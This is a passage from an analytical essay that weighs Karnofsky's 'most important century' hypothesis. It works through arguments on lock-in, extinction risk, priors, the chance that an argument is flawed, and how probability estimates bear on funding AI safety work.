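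Hanson expects the population to grow until its members have to work nearly all the time to survive. Nobody would have chosen that outcome, but it would be lasting and fairly specific, so his objection doesn't imply that the future would be unpredictable.

### Three kinds of long-run future

Karnofsky uses this point to distinguish three possibilities. In the first, which he calls full discretionary lock-in, a government or coalition fixes whatever features of its society it likes. In the second, military competition continues, with the predictable result that the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy. In the third, society stays free and keeps changing in ways nobody can foresee, perhaps because people took steps to prevent the other two.

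He then argues that if all three are possible and this century determines which one happens, there would be a good case for calling it the most important century for all intelligent life. This would hold even if the result were continuing change, because one of the other two could have fixed the character of the galaxy instead.

The chance of the second sense of the claim therefore depends on which futures count. As an illustration, Karnofsky supposes that the three are equally likely. With his minimum of 33% for the first sense, that gives:

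| Futures that count towards the second sense | Last step | Second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen lock-in only | 1/3 | 11% |
| Chosen lock-in and predictable competition | 2/3 | 22% |
| All three, if this century decides between them | 1 | 33% |

People who study lock-in define it differently. *What is lock-in?*, a collection of definitions, includes a broad one, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time. A galaxy full of hard-working, aggressive beings would qualify. Riedel's narrower definition requires an AGI singleton whose values do not change. "Singleton" is Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, so a galaxy of competing powers cannot be locked in under Riedel's definition.

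The last row of the table also depends on this century's decision being final, and another of Karnofsky's arguments makes that doubtful. He points out that a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind later, but one that chooses it for even a few years may never be able to undo it. Given enough time, lock-in therefore becomes likely. If an open society has a 1% chance of locking itself in each century, the chance that it has done so is 63% after 100 centuries and over 99% after 500.

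But if lock-in can happen in any century, it will probably happen in a later one. In the same example, the chance that it happens this century is only 1%. Karnofsky replies that digital people could think much faster than humans, so much social change could fit into the last decades of the century. If they ran 100 times faster, ten years would contain ten centuries of their experience, and the chance of lock-in this century would rise to about 10%.

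### What is left without lock-in

If lock-in is impossible, the 50% becomes zero, and so does the 17% for the second sense, unless predictable competition counts. The 33% for the first sense is unchanged, because it comes only from the two earlier steps, and Cold Takes defines that sense without saying how long the results must last.

For this reason, Karnofsky considers lock-in a less serious weak point than automation. The hypothesis fails in both senses if AI cannot automate enough of science, but he thinks most of its spirit survives without lock-in, because he cares more about whether the series identifies a badly neglected issue than whether its title is literally true.

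The first sense matters less, though, the faster this century's influence fades. If each later century removed a tenth of this century's remaining influence, the total would equal about ten centuries at full strength, compared with a million centuries if each removed one part in a million. The transition would be the last one humans could shape in either case, but if a tenth were lost each century, it would matter little to anyone living 10,000 years from now.

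### Later revolutions of the same size

When Karnofsky published his probabilities, a reader objected in the comments that he tended to conflate two claims, one about when transformative AI will arrive and the other about whether any later century will matter more. If AI brings a change at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, several more changes of that size might follow before anyone builds a stable galactic civilization. The reader thought that the number of such changes could alter the probability that this is the most important century by a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, while making little difference to what people should do now.

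If k revolutions of similar importance follow in later centuries, and nothing marks out this century's as special, the chance that this century's is the largest is 1/(k + 1). That chance is 50% with one later revolution, 10% with nine and 1% with 99. The last two correspond to the reader's factors of ten and a hundred.

This discount shouldn't apply to the whole of Karnofsky's 33%. In worlds where lock-in follows soon after transformative AI, there are no later revolutions of the same importance. If half of the 33% consists of such worlds, they contribute 17% whatever k is. With nine later revolutions, the other half contributes about 2%, for a total of 18%. Dividing the full 33% by ten would give 3%, but that would ignore the third step's claim about lock-in. The objection doesn't apply to the first sense of the claim, because revolutions among digital people would not give humans another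 chance to shape the end of their own era.

Another reader replied that a century can be the most important without containing the most important invention. It seems arbitrary whether the Industrial Revolution matters more than the Agricultural Revolution or AI, but the thousand years after the Industrial Revolution are still likely to be the most important millennium, because so much of the remaining growth and technical change will happen in them. The reader expected later revolutions as important as transformative AI, but thought AI had a good chance of speeding up progress enough to bring many of them into the same century. The reader saw no real way to argue for a probability as low as 10%.

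If m of the k later revolutions fall in this century, the chance that it contains the largest rises to (m + 1)/(k + 1). With nine later revolutions, four of which arrive this century, the chance rises from 10% to 50%. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that AI brings all the later revolutions into this century and a 50% chance that it brings none. The chance that this century contains the largest is then 55% with nine later revolutions and 50.5% with 99. The number of revolutions hardly matters because the overall chance cannot be lower than the chance of such extreme acceleration. A sceptic who puts the overall chance below 10% must therefore put the chance of such acceleration below 10% too.

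History weakly supports the reply. *The next technological revolution could come this century* counts two technological revolutions since modern humans emerged about 3,000 centuries ago. The Neolithic Revolution began after about 2,900 centuries, and the Industrial Revolution came about 97 centuries later. If transformative AI arrives in 2060, the next gap will have been three centuries. Each gap would then be about a thirtieth as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the following gap would last ten years and the one after that four months, so any number of revolutions would fit before 2100. But this extrapolates from two known gaps and an assumed third, and it runs to infinity like the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*. Slow experiments and the time needed to build factories could end the pattern long before that.

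The reply also makes the arrival date matter more. A delay of a decade or two barely affects the chance of transformative AI by 2100, but if it arrived in 2095, only five years of the century would be left for everything that is supposed to follow.

The first reader thought lock-in this century was less likely than Karnofsky did, having seen good arguments for it only in specific scenarios. The reader could also imagine something else replacing humans, with a huge amount of progress still left for later centuries. Karnofsky replied that he did not want his whole case to depend on lock-in. He still thought the odds of the title being literally true were "decently high", though substantially lower than the odds of transformative AI.

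The same reader asked whether an earlier century might have mattered more because the world wars or the Cold War gave people better opportunities to influence how AI would develop. Karnofsky responds that the effects of those actions were too chaotic to predict. This supports the claim that this century is the most influential, in MacAskill's sense, more than the claim that it is the most important, since an action can have enormous consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

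### Thorstad's argument about the time of perils

People who hold the time of perils view often say that reducing the risk of extinction is extremely valuable because the risk is high. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this conclusion does not follow.

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has value v. If it gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

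v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by f × r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = fv

If the risk is the same in every century, the value of halving it this century doesn't depend on how high it is. At a risk of 20% per century, surviving this century is worth five centuries on average, and halving the risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, so the gain is half a century's value. At a risk of 1%, survival is worth 100 centuries, but halving the risk adds only half a percentage point, so the gain is the same. The two effects cancel because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the expected future. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one century.

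The result changes if the danger is temporary, as the time of perils view says it is. Suppose the risk stays at r for n more centuries after this one and then falls permanently to q. Let s be the chance of surviving those n centuries, (1 − r)ⁿ. The gain is then

fv × (1 − s + s × r/q)

With r at 20%, the gain as a multiple of fv is:

| Dangerous centuries still to come after this one | Risk falls to 1% | Risk falls to 0.1% | Risk falls to 0.01% |
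|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 13 | 128 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 22 | 216 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 24 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The danger has to end soon, and the risk afterward has to be very low. If the danger lasts another 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive it, so it hardly matters how safe the world would have been afterward. Thorstad accepts that a short time of perils would restore the case for reducing extinction risk, but he doubts there are good reasons to expect one.

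Karnofsky's third step, lock-in, would give a reason to expect the risk to fall. A civilization with an even chance of lasting a billion years has to keep its risk of collapse below about 7 in 100 million per century. If such a civilization began right after this century, removing a fraction f of today's 20% risk would be worth nearly three million times fv. Someone who doubts lock-in should therefore be less confident that preventing extinction is so valuable, unless they expect the risk to fall for some other reason. Thorstad assumes that v is positive, but a locked-in society could be terrible, which is why Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default. If that were the likely result, helping humanity survive until then would be harmful.

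Another reply is that later centuries could be worth more than this one. If civilization spreads through space at a constant speed and its value grows with the volume it has reached, its value after i centuries is roughly i³ times v. At a constant 20% risk, the gain is then 605 times fv. The risk no longer cancels out, so the gain is larger when the risk is lower, reaching about 5,400 times fv at 10%. Thorstad's central point still holds, because people who think the risk will stay high still have a weaker case for reducing it.

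Another kind of reply relies on uncertainty about which model is right. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes two people who make it. One says that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The other, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, starts from Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² happy future people. He argues that if this figure has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ expected lives. He adds that this far exceeds any short-term benefit, even if Thorstad's mathematics makes reducing the risk 100 times less valuable.

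The disagreement is much larger than a factor of 100. If humanity survives this century and the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected future after it is five centuries long. With ten billion people in each century, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ people, which is smaller than 10⁵² by a factor of about 10⁴¹. But Bentham's Bulldog's argument doesn't depend on the factor being only 100, because his first point already averages over the possibility that Thorstad is right. For example, using the table's figures, suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger ends with this century and the risk falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% forever. The expected gain is then 21 times fv, and 95% of that comes from the 1% case.

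Reflective Altruism calls this move a gambit because it depends on the small probability being large enough. Even a 1% chance is a substantive claim about the next several thousand years. If the chance of a permanent fall in risk were 1 in 100,000, the expected gain would be 1.02 times fv, almost exactly what Thorstad's original model gives.

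## Prior odds and the chance that the argument itself is flawed

If civilization lasts for billions of years, it will have tens of millions of centuries, and only one of them can be the most important. Someone who knew nothing else about the twenty-first century would give it less than a 1 in 10 million chance of being that one. Statisticians call this starting probability a prior. Karnofsky's minimum for the second sense of the claim is about 1 in 6. To reach that from such a low prior, he needs evidence with a very large Bayes factor, the number by which evidence multiplies the odds, or he needs a good reason to start from a higher prior. Without either, a mistake in his argument is the more likely explanation for his estimate.

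### A random person in a long history

MacAskill makes this objection about people instead of centuries. He relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which people should start by treating themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing about her sense of humour has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a given person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, that chance falls to one in a million trillion.

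To raise a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, evidence has to multiply the odds by about 10 million. MacAskill points out that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. Reaching 10 million would take about 15 such independent trials, all supporting the same conclusion. The evidence for a hinge of history is mostly informal arguments about the future, which few outside critics have examined in depth.

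A low prior is not enough to refute a claim. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of occurring, but someone who deals out the pack should still believe the order she sees. If the cards come out in perfect order by suit, though, she should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls such a result "fishy", because a fairly plausible alternative explanation would make it likely. He thinks the apparent evidence that we live at the hinge of history is fishy too, because poor reasoning could easily produce it. People notice what is happening around them more than what may happen later, and those who want more action to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. He cites Li Si, a philosopher of China's Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify the world because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

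An earlier version of the paper, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), gives a rough estimate of how strong the evidence is. People at the hinge of history would almost certainly see signs of it, but people who lived through the Reformation or the world wars might have seen such signs too. MacAskill therefore guesses that any other century has about a 1% chance of looking like the hinge. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to 1 in 1,000. He put his final probability between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up".

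### Priors that allow for extinction or favour early times

MacAskill asks whether we are the most influential of an astronomical number of people, which makes humanity's survival part of the claim. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that Parfit meant something different, namely that our time is decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we knew that an astronomical number of people would follow us, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

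Mogensen also shows that uncertainty about survival can raise the prior enormously. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, which would make N 7,700. This possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior, which is about 13 orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

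This correction raises the probability of Parfit's claim more than that of Karnofsky's. Nearly all the extra probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, and those futures cannot contain the galaxy-wide civilization that Karnofsky's second sense requires. In a note added to the forum version in 2020, MacAskill says he is arguing against the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future follows. The low prior still applies to that combined claim.

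The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the forum version, rejected the uniform prior. He thinks the prior should fall over time, because extinction or lock-in cannot happen later if it has already happened. He suggested Laplace's rule, which Davidson later extended to AGI, or a variant that gives about half the probability. If humans have lived through 2,000 centuries without such an event, the chance of one in the next century is about 1 in 2,000, or 1 in 4,000 with the variant. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% with the variant.

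MacAskill replied that Laplace's rule fails for similar claims. Under the rule, the first person would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. If there will only ever be three people, their chances of being the most influential should add up to 100%, but the rule gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 75%. The prior also depends on whether one starts counting from the origin of humans, of civilization or of computers. Ord answered that he would not apply the rule to strength, because one strong person doesn't prevent a stronger one from being born later. He also objected that MacAskill's approach would make extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible.

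Ord and MacAskill disagree partly because Ord's prior is for an event, while MacAskill's is for a place in a ranking. Another commenter compared this to the difference between the first year in which someone is named Steve and the year with the most Steves. We could reasonably expect the first Steve to appear early in history without expecting the year with the most Steves to be early too. Karnofsky's three steps are events, so a prior like Ord's suits them better, but "most important" is a ranking.

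Ord's 5% estimate matters even to a reader who doubts it. If she gives his method a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise accepts a prior of 1 in 10 million, her overall prior is about 0.01 × 5%, or 1 in 2,000. To keep a prior as low as 1 in 10 million, she would have to be almost certain that Ord is wrong.

### Whether influence has been rising

MacAskill has a separate argument, based on the growth of knowledge, that doesn't depend on priors. He asks whether a well-educated European in 1600 should have spent money trying to improve the long-run future directly or passed it on to us. That European believed that witches could summon storms, that piles of straw produced mice, and that slavery was natural, and would probably have spent the money badly. People in 1970 knew more, but they had not heard of nuclear winter, and hardly anyone had studied the ethics of future populations. If knowledge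 keeps growing, people in later centuries should be more influential than we are.

Mogensen replies that this argument conflicts with the first. It implies that we are more influential than any of the at least 100 billion people who lived before us, which the self-sampling assumption also makes very unlikely. He also finds MacAskill's distinction between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but seems to count shaping a society's values through religion as direct influence.

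Mogensen adds that a rise in the value of spending does not show that people should invest. Suppose a unit of money, whether spent or invested, did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 10 today. Direct influence has risen tenfold, but investing is still no better than spending.

The trend is also weak evidence about what would happen after a lock-in. On the value lock-in view, influence should rise until the decisive technology arrives and then fall almost to zero. Both sides would therefore expect influence to have risen until now. If influence peaked in 2060, people today would not be the most influential, but this could still be the most influential century.

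MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on a single planet, so one disaster could affect everyone, and one person can communicate with almost anyone. Economic growth is also too fast to last. If it continued at 2% a year for 10,000 years, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy 10¹⁹ times the size of today's. MacAskill says that if there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, there is at least a 10% chance that we live in the most influential 10,000 years. But a 10% chance spread evenly over those 100 centuries gives each century, including ours, a chance of 1 in 1,000.

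### From 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000

Karnofsky reaches the same 1 in 1,000 by different reasoning. He begins with the sceptic's calculation. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on how "human" is defined, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any one century is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky says this is close to his own biggest past hesitation about the hypothesis.

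He then argues that if humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today must be among the very earliest humans, which makes it more plausible that their time is especially important. Civilization is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He therefore finds it reasonable to expect the launch of a stable galaxy-wide civilization within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 100 centuries. Either assumption gives a particular century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important for that launch.

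Anyone who assumes a long future has already accepted a large coincidence. If a trillion trillion people will live, a random person has only a 1 in 10 trillion chance of being among the first hundred billion, yet we would clearly be very early in that history. We still need to estimate how much more important early centuries are than later ones, and we can't get that from a uniform prior over all of history.

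Karnofsky acknowledges that 1 in 1,000 is still about 100 times lower than his own estimates. A Bayes factor gives the exact size of the gap. A probability of 1 in 6 is odds of 1 to 5, and 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 999 ÷ 5, or about 200. The last column converts each factor into MacAskill's trials:

| Prior for this century | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 6 | Independent trials with a factor of 3 |
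|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2,000,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 5 |
| 1 in 40 (Ord's variant, counting lives) | 8 | 2 |
| 1 in 20 (Laplace's rule, counting lives) | 4 | 1 |

A Bayes factor of 200 means that the evidence is 200 times as likely in the most important century as in any other. Even if the most important century were certain to produce such evidence, only one in 200 other centuries would. Civilization has lasted only about 100 centuries, which is too few to confirm a rate that low.

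MacAskill's guess of 1 in 100 would turn a prior of 1 in 1,000 into 9%, more than half of Karnofsky's 17%, so most of the gap between them comes from the prior. This surprised MacAskill, who told Ord that he would have expected the main disagreement to be about the strength of the arguments for lock-in and a time of perils.

### Using the same fact twice

After reaching 1 in 1,000, Karnofsky lists more ways this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and its current growth rate cannot last more than about another 80 centuries. AI research is also less than a century old.

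A fact like this can go into either the prior or the evidence, as long as it goes in only once. Raising 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 takes a factor of 10,000, and raising that to 1 in 6 takes a further factor of about 200, so the total is about 2 million either way. But the facts overlap. One reason to expect a galactic civilization within 1,000 centuries is that technology is advancing quickly. If a reader accepts 1 in 1,000 for that reason and then raises it to 1 in 100 because the economy is growing quickly, she has counted much of the same evidence twice.

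Karnofsky gets his 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2 from forecasts of AI and its effects, not by starting from 1 in 1,000 and multiplying. But some of those forecasts use the same history of growth, so they can't all count as new evidence. Their new information is more specific, such as how much computing a brain-sized model needs and how quickly the price of computing is falling.

One critic of the series objects that Karnofsky never explains why an unusual century should be more likely to produce transformative AI. Fast growth could make a century unusual without making transformative AI more likely. One possible reason, from MacAskill, is that people try out possible inventions faster when technology advances quickly, so they are more likely to find one that decides the future.

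### The chance that the argument is unsound

The 17% is the probability of Karnofsky's conclusion if his argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that an argument is flawed. If X is the conclusion and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Their main example was the fear that experiments in particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the report is flawed. The total risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

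Real safety arguments have had such flaws. A collider at Brookhaven in the United States had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to observe it if they had. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found the risk tiny.

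Ord and colleagues divide flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium, and the explosion was about two to four times as large as predicted. Karnofsky's calculation is simple, so it is unlikely to contain an error. A mistaken theory of what limits scientific progress would be far more serious, and better estimates of computing costs would not reveal it.

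Suppose a reader gives his argument a 70% chance of being sound. If it is unsound, she falls back on the prior of 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. Her probability for the second sense is 0.7 × 16.7% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or 11.7%. Other assumptions give:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Fallback of 0.1% | Fallback of 5% | Fallback of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15.0% | 15.5% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 11.7% | 13.2% | 14.7% |
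| 50% | 8.4% | 10.8% | 13.3% |

With a fallback near zero, the chance that the argument is sound works like a fourth step in the chain. It reduces 17% to a negligible figure only if the reader is almost sure that the argument fails. With the 0.1% fallback, she would have to give the argument less than about a 5.5% chance of being sound to get below 1%. A small chance of error matters much more when the original estimate is 1 in a billion.

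The 0.1% fallback is also on the low side, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and a reader who rejected Karnofsky's reasoning would still know that AI has been improving quickly. If he was too cautious, the fallback could even be higher than 17%.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 9% chance that both are flawed. Physicists gave two arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe. The first was that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. The second was that if such black holes were stable and could quickly consume the Earth, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy stars that still exist. Karnofsky, however, needs all three of his steps to be right. If each relies on a separate argument with a 90% chance of being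 sound, the chance that all three are sound is 73%.

### When an allowance for error is already included

Multiplying an estimate by the chance that the argument is sound is correct only if the estimate assumed that it was. Cotra's forecast mostly assumes that comparing AI with the brain is a good way to predict when AI will arrive, so a reader who uses her 78% as the first step should allow for that assumption being wrong. Karnofsky, by contrast, chose his 2/3 after considering several methods, so the remaining third probably includes some worlds in which those methods are misleading.

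Suppose Karnofsky thought his argument, if sound, supported a probability of 23.8%, and he reduced this to 16.7% because he gave the argument a 70% chance of being sound. A reader who multiplied by 70% again would get 11.7%, but would be counting the same doubt twice. Ord and colleagues note that an argument can allow for errors in its parts but never fully for the chance that the whole argument is flawed. Some further reduction may therefore be reasonable, but it should cover only the doubts Karnofsky left out.

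A reader who starts with a low prior can also count the same doubt twice. MacAskill's 1% chance that an ordinary century looks like the hinge already allows for poor reasoning, and it limits the Bayes factor to 100. A Bayes factor of 100 raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 9%. Multiplying that 9% by 70% because the reasoning might be poor would discount for poor reasoning a second time.

### Vague claims and missing critics

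The critic who asked for a link between growth and AI also thinks Karnofsky's claim is too vague to test. Karnofsky gives no measure for comparing the importance of two centuries, so nobody can show that another century scores higher. Readers may accept a vague claim even if they would reject every precise version of it. The critic also sees Karnofsky's frequent warnings that his claims sound "wild" as a way to weaken scepticism, because they make it seem unfair to reject the claims for sounding strange.

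This criticism is stronger against the title than against the three steps. People can argue about whether AI will automate research by 2100, or whether humans will then lose their central role, without measuring importance. The lack of a measure is also a problem for sceptics who rely on the prior of 1 in 10 million, because that is the chance of ranking first on a measure nobody has defined.

The economist Philip Trammell points out a different problem in his blog post *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and 10% of the people who reach each step reject it and stop. Only 35% of those who began will accept the conclusion, but they will be the only ones who finished the argument, and 90% of the people who considered any given step will have accepted it. The believers can therefore truthfully say that most informed people reject any given objection,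 even though most people who started objected to some step.

Trammell concludes that even people's choice not to engage with an argument gives some information about whether it is sound. How much depends on why they didn't engage. Suppose experts would ignore a sound argument of this kind 90% of the time and an unsound one 95% of the time. Learning that they had ignored it would lower the chance that it is sound only from 70% to 69%. If they would ignore a sound argument only half the time, and an unsound one still 95% of the time, the chance would fall to 55%.

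Karnofsky thinks there is no expert consensus because no field of experts studies the question. Forecasting transformative AI draws on neuroscience, economics and history as well as computer science, and he compares it to predicting an election, which is different from doing academic political science. He would not rely only on AI researchers, just as he would not rely only on oil or solar companies to forecast climate change. He also thinks waiting for such a field to develop could be harmful. If greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not exist, it would be a mistake to wait decades for the science to develop before trying to reduce emissions.

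Karnofsky says he and his colleagues spent several years looking for fatal flaws in the hypothesis, and that he came to believe it more strongly. His critic says there are few published rebuttals because someone has to make a vague argument precise before refuting it, and people who find it unconvincing have little reason to do that work. The shortage is therefore weak evidence that the argument is sound. The outside reviews of Open Philanthropy's reports count for more, because those reviewers did engage with the work.

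Karnofsky also warns against overly general scepticism. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a good objection to ignoring every claim that lacks an expert consensus, but a weaker one to starting with a low prior, since strong enough evidence can still overcome a low prior.

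## How much decisions depend on the exact probability

In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that even if there were only a 0.1% chance that this is the most important century, "maybe a lot of the stuff still follows", but he immediately added, "I'm not really sure it does". A 0.1% chance is about 170 times lower than his minimum for the second sense of the claim, so if a lot did still follow, the errors in his estimates would hardly matter to anyone deciding what to do. He was explaining why Open Philanthropy had staked a lot of money on the hypothesis, and the reason he gave was that the chance was high. Later in the interview he said that people could reasonably disagree with his numbers, but that sensible guesses would still put the chance above about 10%.

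### Break-even probabilities

Whether 0.1% is enough depends on the project. Suppose a project costs c and does good worth g if this is the most important century, but none otherwise. If the probability that this is the most important century is p, the project is worth doing when p × g > c, which is the same as p > c/g. The ratio c/g is the project's break-even probability.

Take two projects that each cost $1 million. One would do $100 million of good, so it breaks even at 1%. The other would do $10 million of good and breaks even at 10%. If all three of Karnofsky's estimates are wrong by 20% in the same direction, the probability of the second sense could be anywhere from 8.5% to 28.8%:

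| Probability | Expected good, first project | Expected good, second project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 million | $0.01 million |
| 8.5% | $8.5 million | $0.85 million |
| 16.7% | $16.7 million | $1.67 million |
| 28.8% | $28.8 million | $2.88 million |

The first project is worth doing anywhere in Karnofsky's range, so correcting the error would not change the decision. The second is worth doing at 16.7% but not at 8.5%. But funding it when the correct figure is 8.5% would waste only $150,000, while rejecting it when the correct figure is 28.8% would lose $1.88 million. At 0.1%, neither project is worth doing. Karnofsky's remark holds only for projects that would do at least 1,000 times as much good as they cost.

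The cost should include whatever else the money could have done. If $1 million spent on health in poor countries would do $12 million of good, the first project's break-even probability rises from 1% to 12%, and the error begins to matter for that project too. The same reasoning applies to people's time. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many people could reasonably ignore the hypothesis because they were excellent at something else and would give up a lot by switching.

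### High stakes are not enough

How much good a project does depends on how much is at stake and how much the project changes the outcome. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the coin in return for your wallet, and you are almost certain that he is lying. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because doing so is very unlikely to help.

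A high probability of catastrophe from AI is not enough to show that a particular person should work on preventing it. MacAskill similarly argues that even if this is the most influential time in history, a farmer in the Central African Republic may have no access to the opportunities that make it so.

Stakes and influence can also be correlated, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with 100 units of value at stake, or slow, with 20. A project raises the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point in the fast world, where there is little time to act, and by 5 points in the slow one. Its expected gain is 1 unit in either world. Multiplying the average stakes of 60 by the average influence of 3 points gives 1.8 units, nearly twice the correct answer. If the project's effects in the two worlds were swapped,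 the correct answer would be 2.6 units.

The direction of the correlation is unclear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. People who had prepared for those decisions might have unusual influence. But MacAskill points out that rapid change also makes long-term plans unreliable, which removes one of the main advantages of people who care about the distant future.

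Influence also depends on how likely success already is. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, assume that the chance of AGI going well follows an S-shaped curve as research and influence over developers increase. Extra work does little at either end of the curve, where failure or success is nearly certain, and most in the middle. For example, suppose a research programme multiplies the odds of success by 1.1:

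| Chance of success without the programme | Chance with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5% | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 points |
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 points |

Someone who thinks making AI safe is equally likely to be very easy or very hard might summarise her view as a 50% chance of success. But in either case, the programme would raise the chance of success by less than half a percentage point, about a fifth of the gain she would calculate from 50%.

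### Actions that make things worse

An error of size means that an action does more or less good than expected, while an error of sign means that it does harm. Karnofsky discusses errors of sign in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), which describes two views of the transition to advanced AI. People who emphasise caution worry most about developers rushing, so they want to slow AI research and improve relations between the major powers. People who emphasise competition worry most about who develops advanced AI first, so they often want to speed up its development in countries they trust. Each group may see the other's best ideas as harmful.

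Karnofsky was unsure which view was more useful, but he feared people would overrate competition. He thought the answer depended partly on how hard it is to build AI that does what people intend. In an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, estimates of the chance that AI failing to do this would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

Suppose an action has a probability h of helping and would otherwise do an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is then 2h − 1 times what it would be if it were certain to help, so its break-even probability must be divided by the same number:

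| Chance that the action helps | Break-even, first project | Break-even, second project |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 10% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% |
| 55% | 10% | 100% |
| 50% or less | never | never |

With an 80% chance of helping, the second project only just breaks even at Karnofsky's 16.7%. With a 60% chance, it isn't worth doing at any probability in his range. If the chance of helping is below 50%, a higher probability that this is the most important century makes the project worse, because it increases the expected harm.

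The sign can also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026) analyses the timing of superintelligence by its effects on people already alive, many of whom would die before benefiting from it if it were delayed. He finds that moving quickly is often worth a high risk of catastrophe, although many of his calculations favour a brief pause just before full deployment. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would probably accept much less risk. Bostrom also warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good", so even someone sure that caution is right could pursue it in a harmful way.

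In *Call to Vigilance*, Karnofsky says he didn't end his series with the usual appeal for specific action because he was uncertain about what would help. He did think a few things were clearly worthwhile, including technical research on making AI safe and research on which actions would help. But in the 2021 interview he said he could not claim that any of the safety research he funded was making people noticeably safer. He also doubted that sending even $1 trillion to the right place would solve the problem. He has since become more optimistic about finding useful work, and his 2025 interview covered dozens of opportunities to make AI safer.

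### Spending now or investing

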